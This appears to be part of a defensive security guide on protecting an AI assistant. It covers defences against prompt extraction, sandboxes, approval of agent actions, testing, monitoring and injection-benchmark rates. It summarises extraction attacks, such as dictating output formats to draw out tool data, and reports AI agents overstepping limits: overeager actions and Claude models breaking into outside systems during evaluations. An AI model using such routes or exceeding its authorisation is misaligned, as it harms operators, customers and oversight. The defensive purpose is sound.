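| Hardening against encoded requests (Sahu and colleagues) | A reasoning model rewrites the prompt's confidentiality rules | 75% of requests for one common settings format succeeded | 37% | Not measured |
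| Query detection (Nayan and colleagues) | Software blocks suspicious messages before the model receives them | 74–98% of prompts leaked in full | 1–9% | Up to 3.4% of innocent messages blocked, 33 ms added to each |
| Word-matching output filter (Jawad and Brunel) | Software blocks replies that share five consecutive words with the prompt | 43%, or 37% when attackers asked for another language | 9%, or 30% in another language | Not measured |

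### Refusal instructions

A one-sentence instruction to keep the prompt private has a modest benefit. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models from late 2025, using a known prompt. The average similarity between the extracted and true prompts fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though it rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction, which described each type of attack and how to respond, lowered the average to 0.59. The paper gives no score for an uninformed guess, so it is hard to say how much the attacker still learned at 0.59.

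Li and colleagues found that a refusal instruction protected a prompt's details better than its substance. It cut ExtraHerO's keyword recall from 50% to 15%, but similarity of meaning only from 81% to 73%. Both scores rose slightly for output2prompt and PRSA, which infer the prompt from ordinary answers. This is to be expected, because these methods never ask for anything the instruction tells the model to refuse.

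Another simple defence is to add a false prompt. Jawad and Brunel put a decoy about being a superhero before the real instructions. On average, 37% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 43% with no defence, and GPT-4o-mini leaked more with the decoy than without it.

### Protective text found by search

Jawad and Brunel's own method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), treats the wording of the defence as an optimisation problem. It looks for a suffix S to put after the prompt P that leaks as little as possible while keeping the assistant useful:

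```
minimise    L(P + S)
subject to  U(P + S) ≥ 0.9
```

To calculate the leakage L, the researchers send 50 attack messages and measure the share r of the prompt that each reply reproduces. Then L = (1/10) × ln(sum of e^(10r) over all 50 attacks). The exponential makes large values of r dominate the sum, so L mostly reflects the worst leaks. Unlike a simple maximum, L also falls slightly when a lesser leak shrinks, which helps guide the search.

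The usefulness U measures how well the assistant still answers ordinary questions when the suffix is added. GPT-4o writes a reference answer to each question. To get U, the researchers measure how close the assistant's answers are to these references with the suffix, and divide by how close they are without it. A value of 1 means no loss of usefulness.

A model then proposes five suffixes, and the program scores each one by its leakage, with a heavy penalty if usefulness is below 0.9. The program returns the ten best suffixes so far to the model with their scores, and the model writes five more. After at most ten rounds, the operator has a fixed suffix that adds almost nothing to the running cost. The search needs only ordinary API access to the model, but Jawad and Brunel have not yet tested whether a suffix tuned on one model also protects another.

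For the final test, the researchers used attacks that they had not used in the search. The 59 Raccoon attacks succeeded 6% of the time on average, and the rate stayed at 6% when the attackers asked for the prompt in another language. This is easily the best result among the three text-based defences that Jawad and Brunel compared.

The average somewhat overstates how well the defense works, because an attacker needs only one success. If 6% of 59 attacks work, three or four succeed against each prompt, unless the successes are concentrated on a few weak prompts. The tests also used only single messages, and the researchers leave attacks that build up over several turns to future work.

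Usefulness on these prompts stayed between 99.7% and 101.9%. On a second set of prompts, one model scored 115%. The measure records only how closely answers resemble GPT-4o's, so it might not show that an assistant had become reluctant to explain its refund policy because the policy appears in the prompt. An operator should test such questions separately before adopting a suffix.

### Hardening against encoded requests

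Sahu and colleagues focused on requests that ask a model to output its system prompt in an unusual format. They wrote 80 system prompts that each contained something sensitive, such as an invented key, and kept 46 that models had not leaked when asked directly, so any later leak came from the change of format.

Formats that programmers use for settings files were the most effective at drawing out protected content, and one of them succeeded with GPT-4.1-mini 96% of the time. Morse code and emoji worked far less often, perhaps because they look less like ordinary work. Adding a single word to the request could also raise the success rate noticeably.

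As a defence, a reasoning model rewrote each prompt before the assistant was deployed. The new version forbade partial as well as complete disclosure, covered requests that would let someone reconstruct the secret, and gave these rules priority over the user's requests. For the settings format in the table, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the seven models were small or old, and the researchers did not check whether the stricter prompts made the assistants less helpful.

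Partial and paraphrased leaks counted, so the remaining 63% does not mean that the whole prompt leaked each time. That rate is still far too high for a prompt that contains a working key. The weakness of the approach is that the rewritten prompts kept the keys. An attacker cannot extract a key that was never in the prompt, whatever format they choose.

### Detecting the attempt

AdvGuard, a system by Nayan and colleagues, examines messages before they reach the model. A small classifier scores each message and blocks it if it looks like an extraction attempt. AdvGuard then looks for attacks spread over a conversation by linking each message to the most similar earlier one. When a group of linked messages grows unusually large and close-knit, a second classifier judges whether they resemble an attack or harmless use, such as revising a letter.

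The researchers tested AdvGuard in front of four small open models against two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, which adapted to each refusal. Without protection, 74–98% of prompts leaked in full. AdvGuard reduced this to 1–2% for PLeak and 1–9% for LeakAgent. PromptKeeper, an earlier defence, did slightly better in most of the comparisons. If the probabilities behind a reply suggest a leak, it generates a new reply from a dummy prompt. But it needs access to those probabilities and to the prompt, while AdvGuard needs only the user's messages.

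AdvGuard is less suitable for a shop than these results imply. Its second stage starts only after 30 linked messages, and few support chats last that long. In tests that mixed attack messages into ordinary conversations, the first stage alone caught 69% of them and wrongly flagged 2–18% of the innocent messages. On sets of unrelated single messages, it caught more than 95% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of innocent ones.

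Suppose customers send the shop 500,000 messages a year. A 2% false-alarm rate would block 10,000 of those messages to protect a prompt that the shop could publish. An attacker could also spread messages over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues exclude from their tests. They exclude attacks through documents and tools as well, so AdvGuard would not detect an extraction request hidden in a spreadsheet.

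### Checking the reply

Output filters can work no matter how the request arrived. The simplest kind searches the reply for text copied from the prompt. Jawad and Brunel's filter blocked any reply that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, and it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 3%. But when attackers asked for the reply in another language, 48% of attacks succeeded despite the filter, because a translation shares few words with the original.

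Word matching can also block correct answers. The shop's prompt includes the phrase "within 30 days of delivery", which is exactly five words long. A customer who asked how long she had to report a broken mug might get an error message instead of the answer. The shop could exempt lines that are already public, but that covers nearly all of its prompt, so the filter would have almost nothing left to match.

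The case for checking replies is much stronger when they can contain something more sensitive than the prompt. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an attack by the French security firm Quarkslab on a client's customer-support assistant before its public launch. The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, using methods including disguised requests and fake debugging records, and all failed.

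The testers then stopped asking for information and instead dictated the format of the answer. The first such attempt failed, but the next, number 131, worked. The assistant then revealed how it divided work among several agents, which tools it called and with what inputs, what its safety classifier had concluded, and internal procedures written for support staff. In one exchange, the testers asked the same question about a claim twice and got a normal sentence the first time and the tool's raw output the second.

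The system prompt did not leak during the engagement, despite a professional attack. This is a small counterexample to the claim that secrecy is unachievable, but the secrecy achieved little. The assistant had a rule against discussing itself, which applied only to the questions it was asked. The testers' later questions did not mention the assistant, so the rule did not cover them, and nobody had checked the answers.

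El Yadini rebuilt the flaw in a mock assistant for a fictional health insurer, using GPT-4.1-mini because the client's model was unknown. The mock assistant's server passes the model's output to the user unchanged. This reconstruction shows how the leak works but not how often an attempt would succeed.

El Yadini considers output filtering the only fix that works. That is right for material the model needs to answer, but anything else is better kept out of the model's input. Staff procedures should not be in a search index that customers can query, and the application can remove internal fields from an order record before passing it to the model.

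The shop can then check the remaining output with ordinary code. Its assistant should send customers plain sentences, so the application can reject any reply that contains structured data. It can also reject replies that contain internal names, such as the refund tool's, which usually stay the same in translation. It can compare any order number or email address with the logged-in customer's account. An attacker might get around these checks by having the model encode its answer, but the order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's records, so the checks do not have to protect anyone else's.

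The application has to run all of this before it displays anything. Many chat services show a reply word by word as the model writes it, so a filter that checks only the finished reply would act after the customer had read the leak.

### How far hiding shrinks the attack surface

Hiding the system prompt leaves every route into an application open. An attacker can still use the chat box, the uploads and the tools without knowing the instructions. Hiding the prompt can slow him down by making him find things out. How much this helps depends on how hard it would be for him to learn the same facts by using the application normally.

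Some facts in a system prompt are easy to learn without reading it. Anyone can find out which subjects the shop's assistant refuses to discuss by raising them, and a program could try hundreds in an afternoon, so hiding the prompt's wording on these subjects gains almost nothing.

Other facts are hard to test, such as the threshold below which the refund tool pays claims without review. If the threshold is below €200, a fraudster could find it to the nearest euro with about eight claims, by halving the range each time. He would not need those claims if a leaked tool description gave the figure, as the shop's original one did. Without the leak, he has to make real claims, and the refund tool treats the third within six months as suspicious. Secrecy is useful here because it forces him to act in a way that the shop can detect. It would be much less useful if the tool did not count claims.

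The names of internal tools fall somewhere in between. Customers do not normally see them, and Li and colleagues' tests on agents suggest that knowing these names helps an attacker write a more precise injection. The shop should leave them out of replies, since doing so takes little effort, but no permission should depend on a name staying secret.

For the shop, then, a refusal instruction is optional and an optimised suffix is not worth the trouble. Checking replies is worthwhile because it protects order data as well as the prompt.

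The language tutor's company has more to protect and should probably use a suffix like PSM's and a filter that recognises paraphrases. It might also put a unique marker string in the prompt so that it can recognise a copy. But a competitor can still hold a few hundred lessons with the tutor and imitate its teaching. The company can slow copying, but it should not base its business on the prompt, because every paying customer can probe it by questioning the tutor.

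## What the restrictions cost in function, speed and oversight

Some defences against prompt extraction block harmless questions, and CaMeL and similar designs leave legitimate tasks unfinished. Sandboxes and approval steps also cause failures and delays. People who find them too much trouble switch them off, so an overly strict setting can protect less than a looser one.

### Tasks that fail or need extra work

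A sandbox makes some tasks impossible. The shop's microVM, for example, can't total a spreadsheet that fetches its prices from an online source. Anthropic notes in its documentation that some tools need special settings to work in Claude Code's sandbox and that others may have to run outside it.

Software installs fail when the sandbox blocks the download. An operator can install packages in advance, but has to predict which ones the agent will need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code. In 30.8% of them, the agent needed new packages after its first step, because it chose each step only after seeing the previous result. In one session, the agent classified the sentiment of product reviews, then needed more packages to plot them and sort them into topics. With a fixed set of packages and no network, that session would have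 stopped partway. This is less of a problem for the shop, since adding up columns takes the same few packages every time.

Agents can also waste effort on commands that will never work. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's coding agent kept retrying blocked commands without asking for wider permissions. After Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible, the agent recovered from these failures much better.

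Sandboxing is also "high-maintenance", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs configuring.

Discarding a sandbox after each session removes the user's installed tools and settings along with any malicious files. *SideKernel* includes a command that saves packages and settings for later sessions, but that command could also save a planted script. A safer compromise is to save a clean template before the agent reads anything untrusted, then start every session from a copy of it.

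### How much time a sandbox adds

Start-up time depends heavily on whether the sandbox's software is already on the machine. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container whose image, the files it runs from, was stored elsewhere. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held three Python packages. They also restored a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, with one of those packages already loaded, which took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

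A snapshot containing every package would be slow to restore, because restore time grows with snapshot size. In Sivaraman and colleagues' measurements, restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. Their system, Readie, therefore keeps several small snapshots. For each request, it picks the one with the shortest total time to restore and load any missing packages.

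The earlier estimate of 0.3 seconds for each of the shop's microVMs assumes that the image is already on the shop's server. If each of the 20,000 spreadsheets a year were delayed by 17.4 seconds, the total would be 97 hours instead of 100 minutes. An operator can also keep a pool of sandboxes running, ready for use. *AgentBound* (2025) found that sandboxing the programs that supply tools to an agent added a few hundred milliseconds at start-up, which is negligible when the agent calls the same program many times.

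Once a sandbox is running, the slowdown depends on the workload. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents the strictest design in the table below. The design puts the agent and the software that enforces its security policy in separate virtual machines, and the processor protects each from the other and from the host. The policy should then hold even if the agent takes over its own virtual machine.

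| Sandbox | Work measured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock, a process sandbox (Wang and Zheng) | Database requests | None measurable |
| Docker container (Wang and Zheng) | Database requests | About 24% fewer per second |
| gVisor (*Caging the Agents*) | Reading files in sequence | 20–40% |
| Airlock (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Files and short network messages | Under 15% |
| Airlock (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Large network transfers | Half the speed or less |

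These losses will barely affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model, but they matter more for jobs that move a lot of data.

### Why people work without a sandbox

For *SideKernel*, Dimitrios Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Of these, 26 used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. Among the 33 who had used one, the most common complaints were getting network connections to work and having to set everything up from scratch (eight people each), followed by sharing files with the host (seven). Of the 35 who had never tried one, 60% had not considered it and about a quarter thought the security wasn't worth the effort.

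This was an informal survey of the author's contacts and fellow students. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among developers generally.

Some users also resist permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, though some of those sessions may run inside a separate container.

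### Asking a person to approve each action

Having a person approve each action may not avoid the trade-off, even though it lets the agent do anything the person allows. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests, and it put the figure at 97% in August 2026. It attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

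Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment Anthropic published in August is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

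Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

A sandbox reduces permission requests by letting the agent work freely inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these requests by 84%. Betts and colleagues report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

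Fewer interruptions save time, but they may not make people much more careful. Even the testers who had seen few requests approved most of the dangerous commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those plans are probably rejected over taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Operators should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only about things the person can judge.

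### Letting a model approve the actions

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to another model. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. For other actions, such as shell commands, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could contain a persuasive excuse, or the tools' results, which could contain an injected instruction.

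The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its staff and on 52 overeager ones, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the second stage, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

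Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are overeager (these volumes are also invented). The check blocks about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and 16 or 17 of the overeager ones, and lets 3 or 4 overeager actions through. About seven in ten blocks are therefore mistakes, but the agent usually just looks for another way to do the job. An overeager action that gets through could delete a shared database. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain, since it comes from only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

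Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, far more than people did. Results were much worse in an independent test, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tried the automatic approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous requests. The approvers passed 54–93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 10–37% of those within it.

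The main problem was missing information. In one task, the user asked to have old experiment files deleted but did not mention that colleagues' files were off limits. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' earlier results. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the approvers missed only 8–26% of the actions that went too far and blocked 2–3% of permitted ones.

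Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 reruns of whole tasks, none proposed an action outside the limits, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. A clear restriction can therefore improve function. However, the researchers took the wording of the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would forget some of the rules.

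An approver may also need to know what a command will do. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a sandbox to produce a short report of a command's effects. In one case, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool. Auto mode allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. The report showed this, so the approver blocked the command, and the agent copied the files itself. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

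Some engineers who rely on auto mode still switch it off for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes one who checks every tool call himself when working on live infrastructure. Others keep manual control of messages to colleagues.

This kind of approver would do little to protect the shop, because it checks whether an action matches what the user wants, and a customer making a false claim wants the refund.

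### How isolation caused problems in Cowork

Anthropic at first ran Cowork's control loop inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage, because no program outside could exempt a command from the sandbox. In Claude Code, an injected prompt or a tired user can sometimes lead to such an exemption.

When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept running the agent's code inside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. But the virtual machine would no longer limit the damage from a bug in the loop's own software.

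The company also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. They had been harder to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with databases on the host.

The other problem was that the virtual machine used to contain Claude in Cowork also hid its activity from customers' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on staff computers for signs of an attack, but this software detected the virtual machine only as a single opaque process.

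Anthropic kept the virtual machine and lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must monitor its computers in real time may therefore prefer a process sandbox, even though its boundary is weaker.

### Weighing a restriction against the tasks it blocks

An operator can compare restrictions by estimating the worst loss without each one, the worst loss with it, and the number of legitimate tasks it would block or delay. The operator should first restrict access that could cause a large loss and that people rarely need. If people constantly need access that could cause a large loss, it is better to narrow it than remove it.

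The table applies this to the shop's five tools. All the figures are invented.

| Tool | Worst case without the restriction | Restriction | Worst case with it | Legitimate uses blocked or delayed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Customers' data sent to anyone, or fraud in the shop's name | Remove the tool | No loss through this tool | 200 of 200, all requests for a written summary |
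| Run code on spreadsheets | Everything the server can reach | MicroVM with no network | The uploaded file and a false total | 100 of 20,000, where the file needs online data |
| Look up orders | 400,000 orders | Only the logged-in customer's orders | That customer's orders | 500 of 60,000, mostly questions about gifts |
| Issue refunds | €24 million in one conversation | €200 per customer per month | €200 in one conversation | 600 of 30,000, which wait for staff |
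| Search help pages | A planted page misleads everyone who asks about its subject | A second person approves each edit | A planted page that the second person missed | None, but corrections appear later |

The shop removes the email tool first, because doing so prevents a serious loss and inconveniences only 200 customers. The microVM is almost as easy to justify. The shop can't remove the lookup and refund tools without making the assistant useless, but limiting what they can do prevents nearly all of the possible loss and affects at most 2% of requests.

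The shop can use the same comparison to decide when to stop adding restrictions. Requiring staff to approve every refund could prevent a further loss of up to €200 per conversation, but it would delay another 29,400 claims. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,470 hours of staff time a year.

It might also make large claims less safe, because staff would face about 82 requests a day and would probably start approving them out of habit. With the €200 limit, they get fewer than two a day and have time to read them.

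This method leaves out the likelihood of each loss because operators seldom know it. When two tools have similar worst cases, the shop can deal first with the one that brings in more text from strangers, such as the spreadsheet tool.

Anthropic advises starting with minimal permissions and expanding them as needed. A looser setting is reasonable when it adds little to the worst case. If large customers' spreadsheets often take longer to process than the 30-second limit allows, the shop can allow two minutes, since a hostile program would still be confined to the same machine and would gain only more time there. If 600 refund claims are too many for staff to handle, raising the limit to €300 might halve the number. One hijacked conversation could then cost €100 more, but the daily cap of €5,000 would still apply.

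The shop's developers can also let a coding agent download packages and run without approvals if it works in a disposable container, on a copy of the shop's software with made-up orders. The same agent would need much tighter limits if it had the password to the live database.

The lookup tool should stay as it is, even if someone asking about a gift has to wait for a member of staff, because a leak of 400,000 addresses could not be undone.

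## Testing the restrictions and watching them in use

The order lookup protects those 400,000 addresses only if its filter works in the live system, where one wrong setting could disable it without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Trying to load an outside web page from that environment beforehand would probably have revealed the mistake.

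### An acceptance test in five steps

An acceptance test is a fixed series of checks that a system must pass before it goes live. The shop runs its test on a full copy of the application, with invented customers and a payment account that moves no real money. It repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the sandbox.

The test starts with a program in the spreadsheet microVM trying to read a file outside its folders, change the uploaded spreadsheet, look up a domain name and open a web page. All four attempts must fail, but the program must still be able to read the spreadsheet and save a result. The shop also sends its proxy a request for the model maker's file storage and another with a stranger's key, and the proxy must refuse both.

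These attempts have to run the same way as the agent's own commands. Anthropic warns that commands the user types at Claude Code's prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so typing a forbidden command there usually doesn't test the sandbox. The tester has to ask Claude to run it. If the command fails, Claude may offer to retry it without the sandbox, and the tester should decline. But if a permission rule already allows the command, the retry can run without a prompt, so a forbidden write may succeed even though the sandbox blocked it the first time.

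Next, the shop checks that one customer cannot see another's data. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent that was able to cancel a stranger's gym booking because the booking system did not check who was asking. The shop creates two test customers, Anna and Ben, and puts a unique string in Ben's orders and past chats. While Ben's session is also open, a tester logged in as Anna asks for Ben's order in the chat and then requests it directly from the lookup tool. The tester searches for Ben's string in the replies and in everything the model received. If the string reached the model, the filter has failed, even if the string does not appear in a reply.

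In the third step, a short script replaces the model and makes the worst calls that the tools will accept, so the result does not depend on whether the model would make them. The script requests a €200 refund and then another €1, starts a new conversation and tries again, and requests a refund for someone else's order. It also sends two €200 requests at the same time. A badly written refund tool may read a running total of zero for both requests before it records either payment, and so pay €400. Finally, the script requests €200 for each of 30 test customers. The tool should pay the first 25 requests, which use up the €5,000 daily limit, and send the other five to staff.

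In the fourth step, the tester disables one component at a time, first stopping the virtual machine software, then damaging the sandbox's settings file, then shutting down the proxy. Each time, the application should pass the claim to staff without running any code from the spreadsheet. The shop's developers need a similar check on their own computers, because Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. A developer who wants Claude Code to refuse both to start without a sandbox and to retry commands outside it has to change two separate settings.

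The last step is to assume that the whole system prompt is public. Testers receive the prompt, the tool descriptions and the retrieved policies, then repeat the earlier attacks. The shop passes if they still cannot see another customer's data or obtain more than €200. Large companies have to expect their prompts to become public. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that a hacker known as Pliny posted system prompts and tool definitions for Claude Fable 5.2 on the day of its release. The text ran to 953,659 characters, about 30 times as long as the version Anthropic had published.

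### Marker strings and decoy credentials

A test only shows how the system behaves that day, so the shop also monitors the system continuously. It puts a canary in the system prompt, a random marker string such as `mug-7f3a9c41` that would never occur by chance. The application searches every reply for the canary before displaying the reply. A match means that the model is copying its instructions. If each tool description and internal policy has a different canary, a match also identifies which text leaked. Staff can search public websites for the same strings.

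A marker misses paraphrases, just as a word-matching filter does, and an attacker who notices the marker can ask the model to leave it out. Finding no matches is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

A decoy credential is a key or password that grants no access and that no program needs. If anyone tries to use it, the service rejects it and alerts staff. Most alerts require someone to distinguish suspicious behaviour from normal use, but a decoy has no normal use, so nearly every alert it triggers deserves attention. The exceptions are mistakes by the shop's staff, such as a new programmer who finds the key and tries it.

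The shop can leave one decoy key beside the settings on its application server and a different one inside the spreadsheet microVM. Code in the microVM has no network connection, so it cannot use the key from there. If someone tries that key from elsewhere, it must have left the microVM, and the shop learns that a restriction has failed. Decoys do not belong in the system prompt, because the model might use one as if it were a real key and raise a false alarm. An attacker may recognise a decoy and avoid it.

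### What to log, and who can stop the assistant

For every tool call, the shop records the time, the conversation, the logged-in customer, the prompt version, the inputs, and which rule allowed or refused the call. The proxy records each destination and the amount of data sent. The server that runs the microVMs records every start, failure and deletion. These records go to a separate system, where the assistant's software can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

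The shop also records which help pages and files the model had read before each call, because a list of calls does not show what led to them. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. If 20 customers receive refunds they did not ask for, staff can see from these records that all 20 conversations included a help page someone edited that morning.

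Such records may have to be kept for months, because an incident can go unnoticed that long. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three of the four break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

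The shop deletes its full traces after 30 days to protect customers' privacy, which would have destroyed the evidence in a case like this. As a compromise, it can keep tool-call records for a year without the customers' messages.

| Failure | How it shows itself | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox did not start, but the code ran anyway | A spreadsheet total with no matching microVM in the log | Stop accepting spreadsheets |
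| Traffic gets round the proxy | The firewall lists a connection that the proxy does not | Block the machine's network access |
| One customer's data reaches another | A record's customer number differs from the logged-in customer's, or a test marker turns up | Switch off the lookup tool |
| A refund limit exists only in the prompt | Payments above the limit, or a refund tool that has never refused a claim | Switch off refunds |
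| Injected text misuses a permitted tool | Normal-looking calls that cluster after one file or help page | Remove the page, review those conversations |
| The prompt leaks | A marker in a reply or on a public website | Check that no secrets were in it |
| Someone steals a credential | An attempt to use a decoy, or a real key used from an unfamiliar address | Cancel the key |
| Staff approve claims out of habit | Nearly every approval takes a few seconds | Send fewer claims for approval |

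Each alert needs a named person who must respond within a set time. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that an OpenAI team saw a warning sign weeks before the company responded to the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Green also reports that in September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside the company.

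At the shop, any member of the support team can switch off refunds or the whole assistant without asking permission, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. Switching either back on takes two people, one of whom has investigated the alert. Some events, such as the use of a decoy key, should stop the assistant automatically. The stop has to work outside the model, because the model may be the component that has failed. The broker stops attaching keys to requests, the tools reject all calls, and the server shuts down any running microVMs.

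Staff should practise responding to an alert and time how long it takes from the alert to the last tool call. A slow response to a refund fault can cost at most €5,000 a day. The harm from a fault that shows customers one another's orders has no such limit, so that alert should go to someone who is awake.

### What a clean test result proves

The refund tool's code makes the same decision each time it gets the same request, so testers learn more by varying the requests than by repeating one 300 times. A model, however, may refuse an injected instruction 99 times and follow it the next time. Testers therefore have to estimate how often the model fails, and a few tests without a failure can make a system look much safer than it is.

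Suppose the true chance of failure in each trial is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. The true rate could also be much lower, or zero. If 1,000 people a year tried to inject instructions into the shop's assistant, about ten would succeed at a 1% rate. The shop would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

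The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. Sending one malicious spreadsheet 300 times tests that attack thoroughly but shows almost nothing about how the system would handle a different spreadsheet. Real attackers also choose whatever works, so no sample of past attacks fully represents what they will try.

The chance that a restriction fails at least once grows with repeated attempts, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 9.5%.

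### Why published attack rates do not follow the formula

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts, below the 9.5% that this formula predicts. Results for other Claude models also fall below the prediction.

| Model | Success at the first attempt | Success after more attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
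|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last three rows are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests. Because the rows come from different tests, they cannot be used to rank the models, but each row can be compared with its own prediction.

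One reason for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If an attacker can never succeed in 95% of scenarios but succeeds 2% of the time in the other 5%, the average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%. The average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 4.3%, and more attempts can never raise it above 5%. Repeated attempts may also be similar, in which case a model that has refused one will probably refuse the next.

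Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on later attempts. The two effects can cancel out, so even a close match with the formula would not prove that the attempts were independent.

Rounding matters too when rates are this low. "About 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and over that range the formula predicts between 5% and 14% after 100 attempts. Five of Fable 5.1's 7,124 runs failed, or 0.07%. Using that figure instead of 0.1% gives a prediction of 1.0% after 15 attempts, the same as Gray Swan measured.

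Fable 5.1 did better than other companies' models on the current edition of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of those models, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that this model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document.

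Scores from different editions are hard to compare. Opus 5 scored 2.0% at its release, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in the September results, which cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

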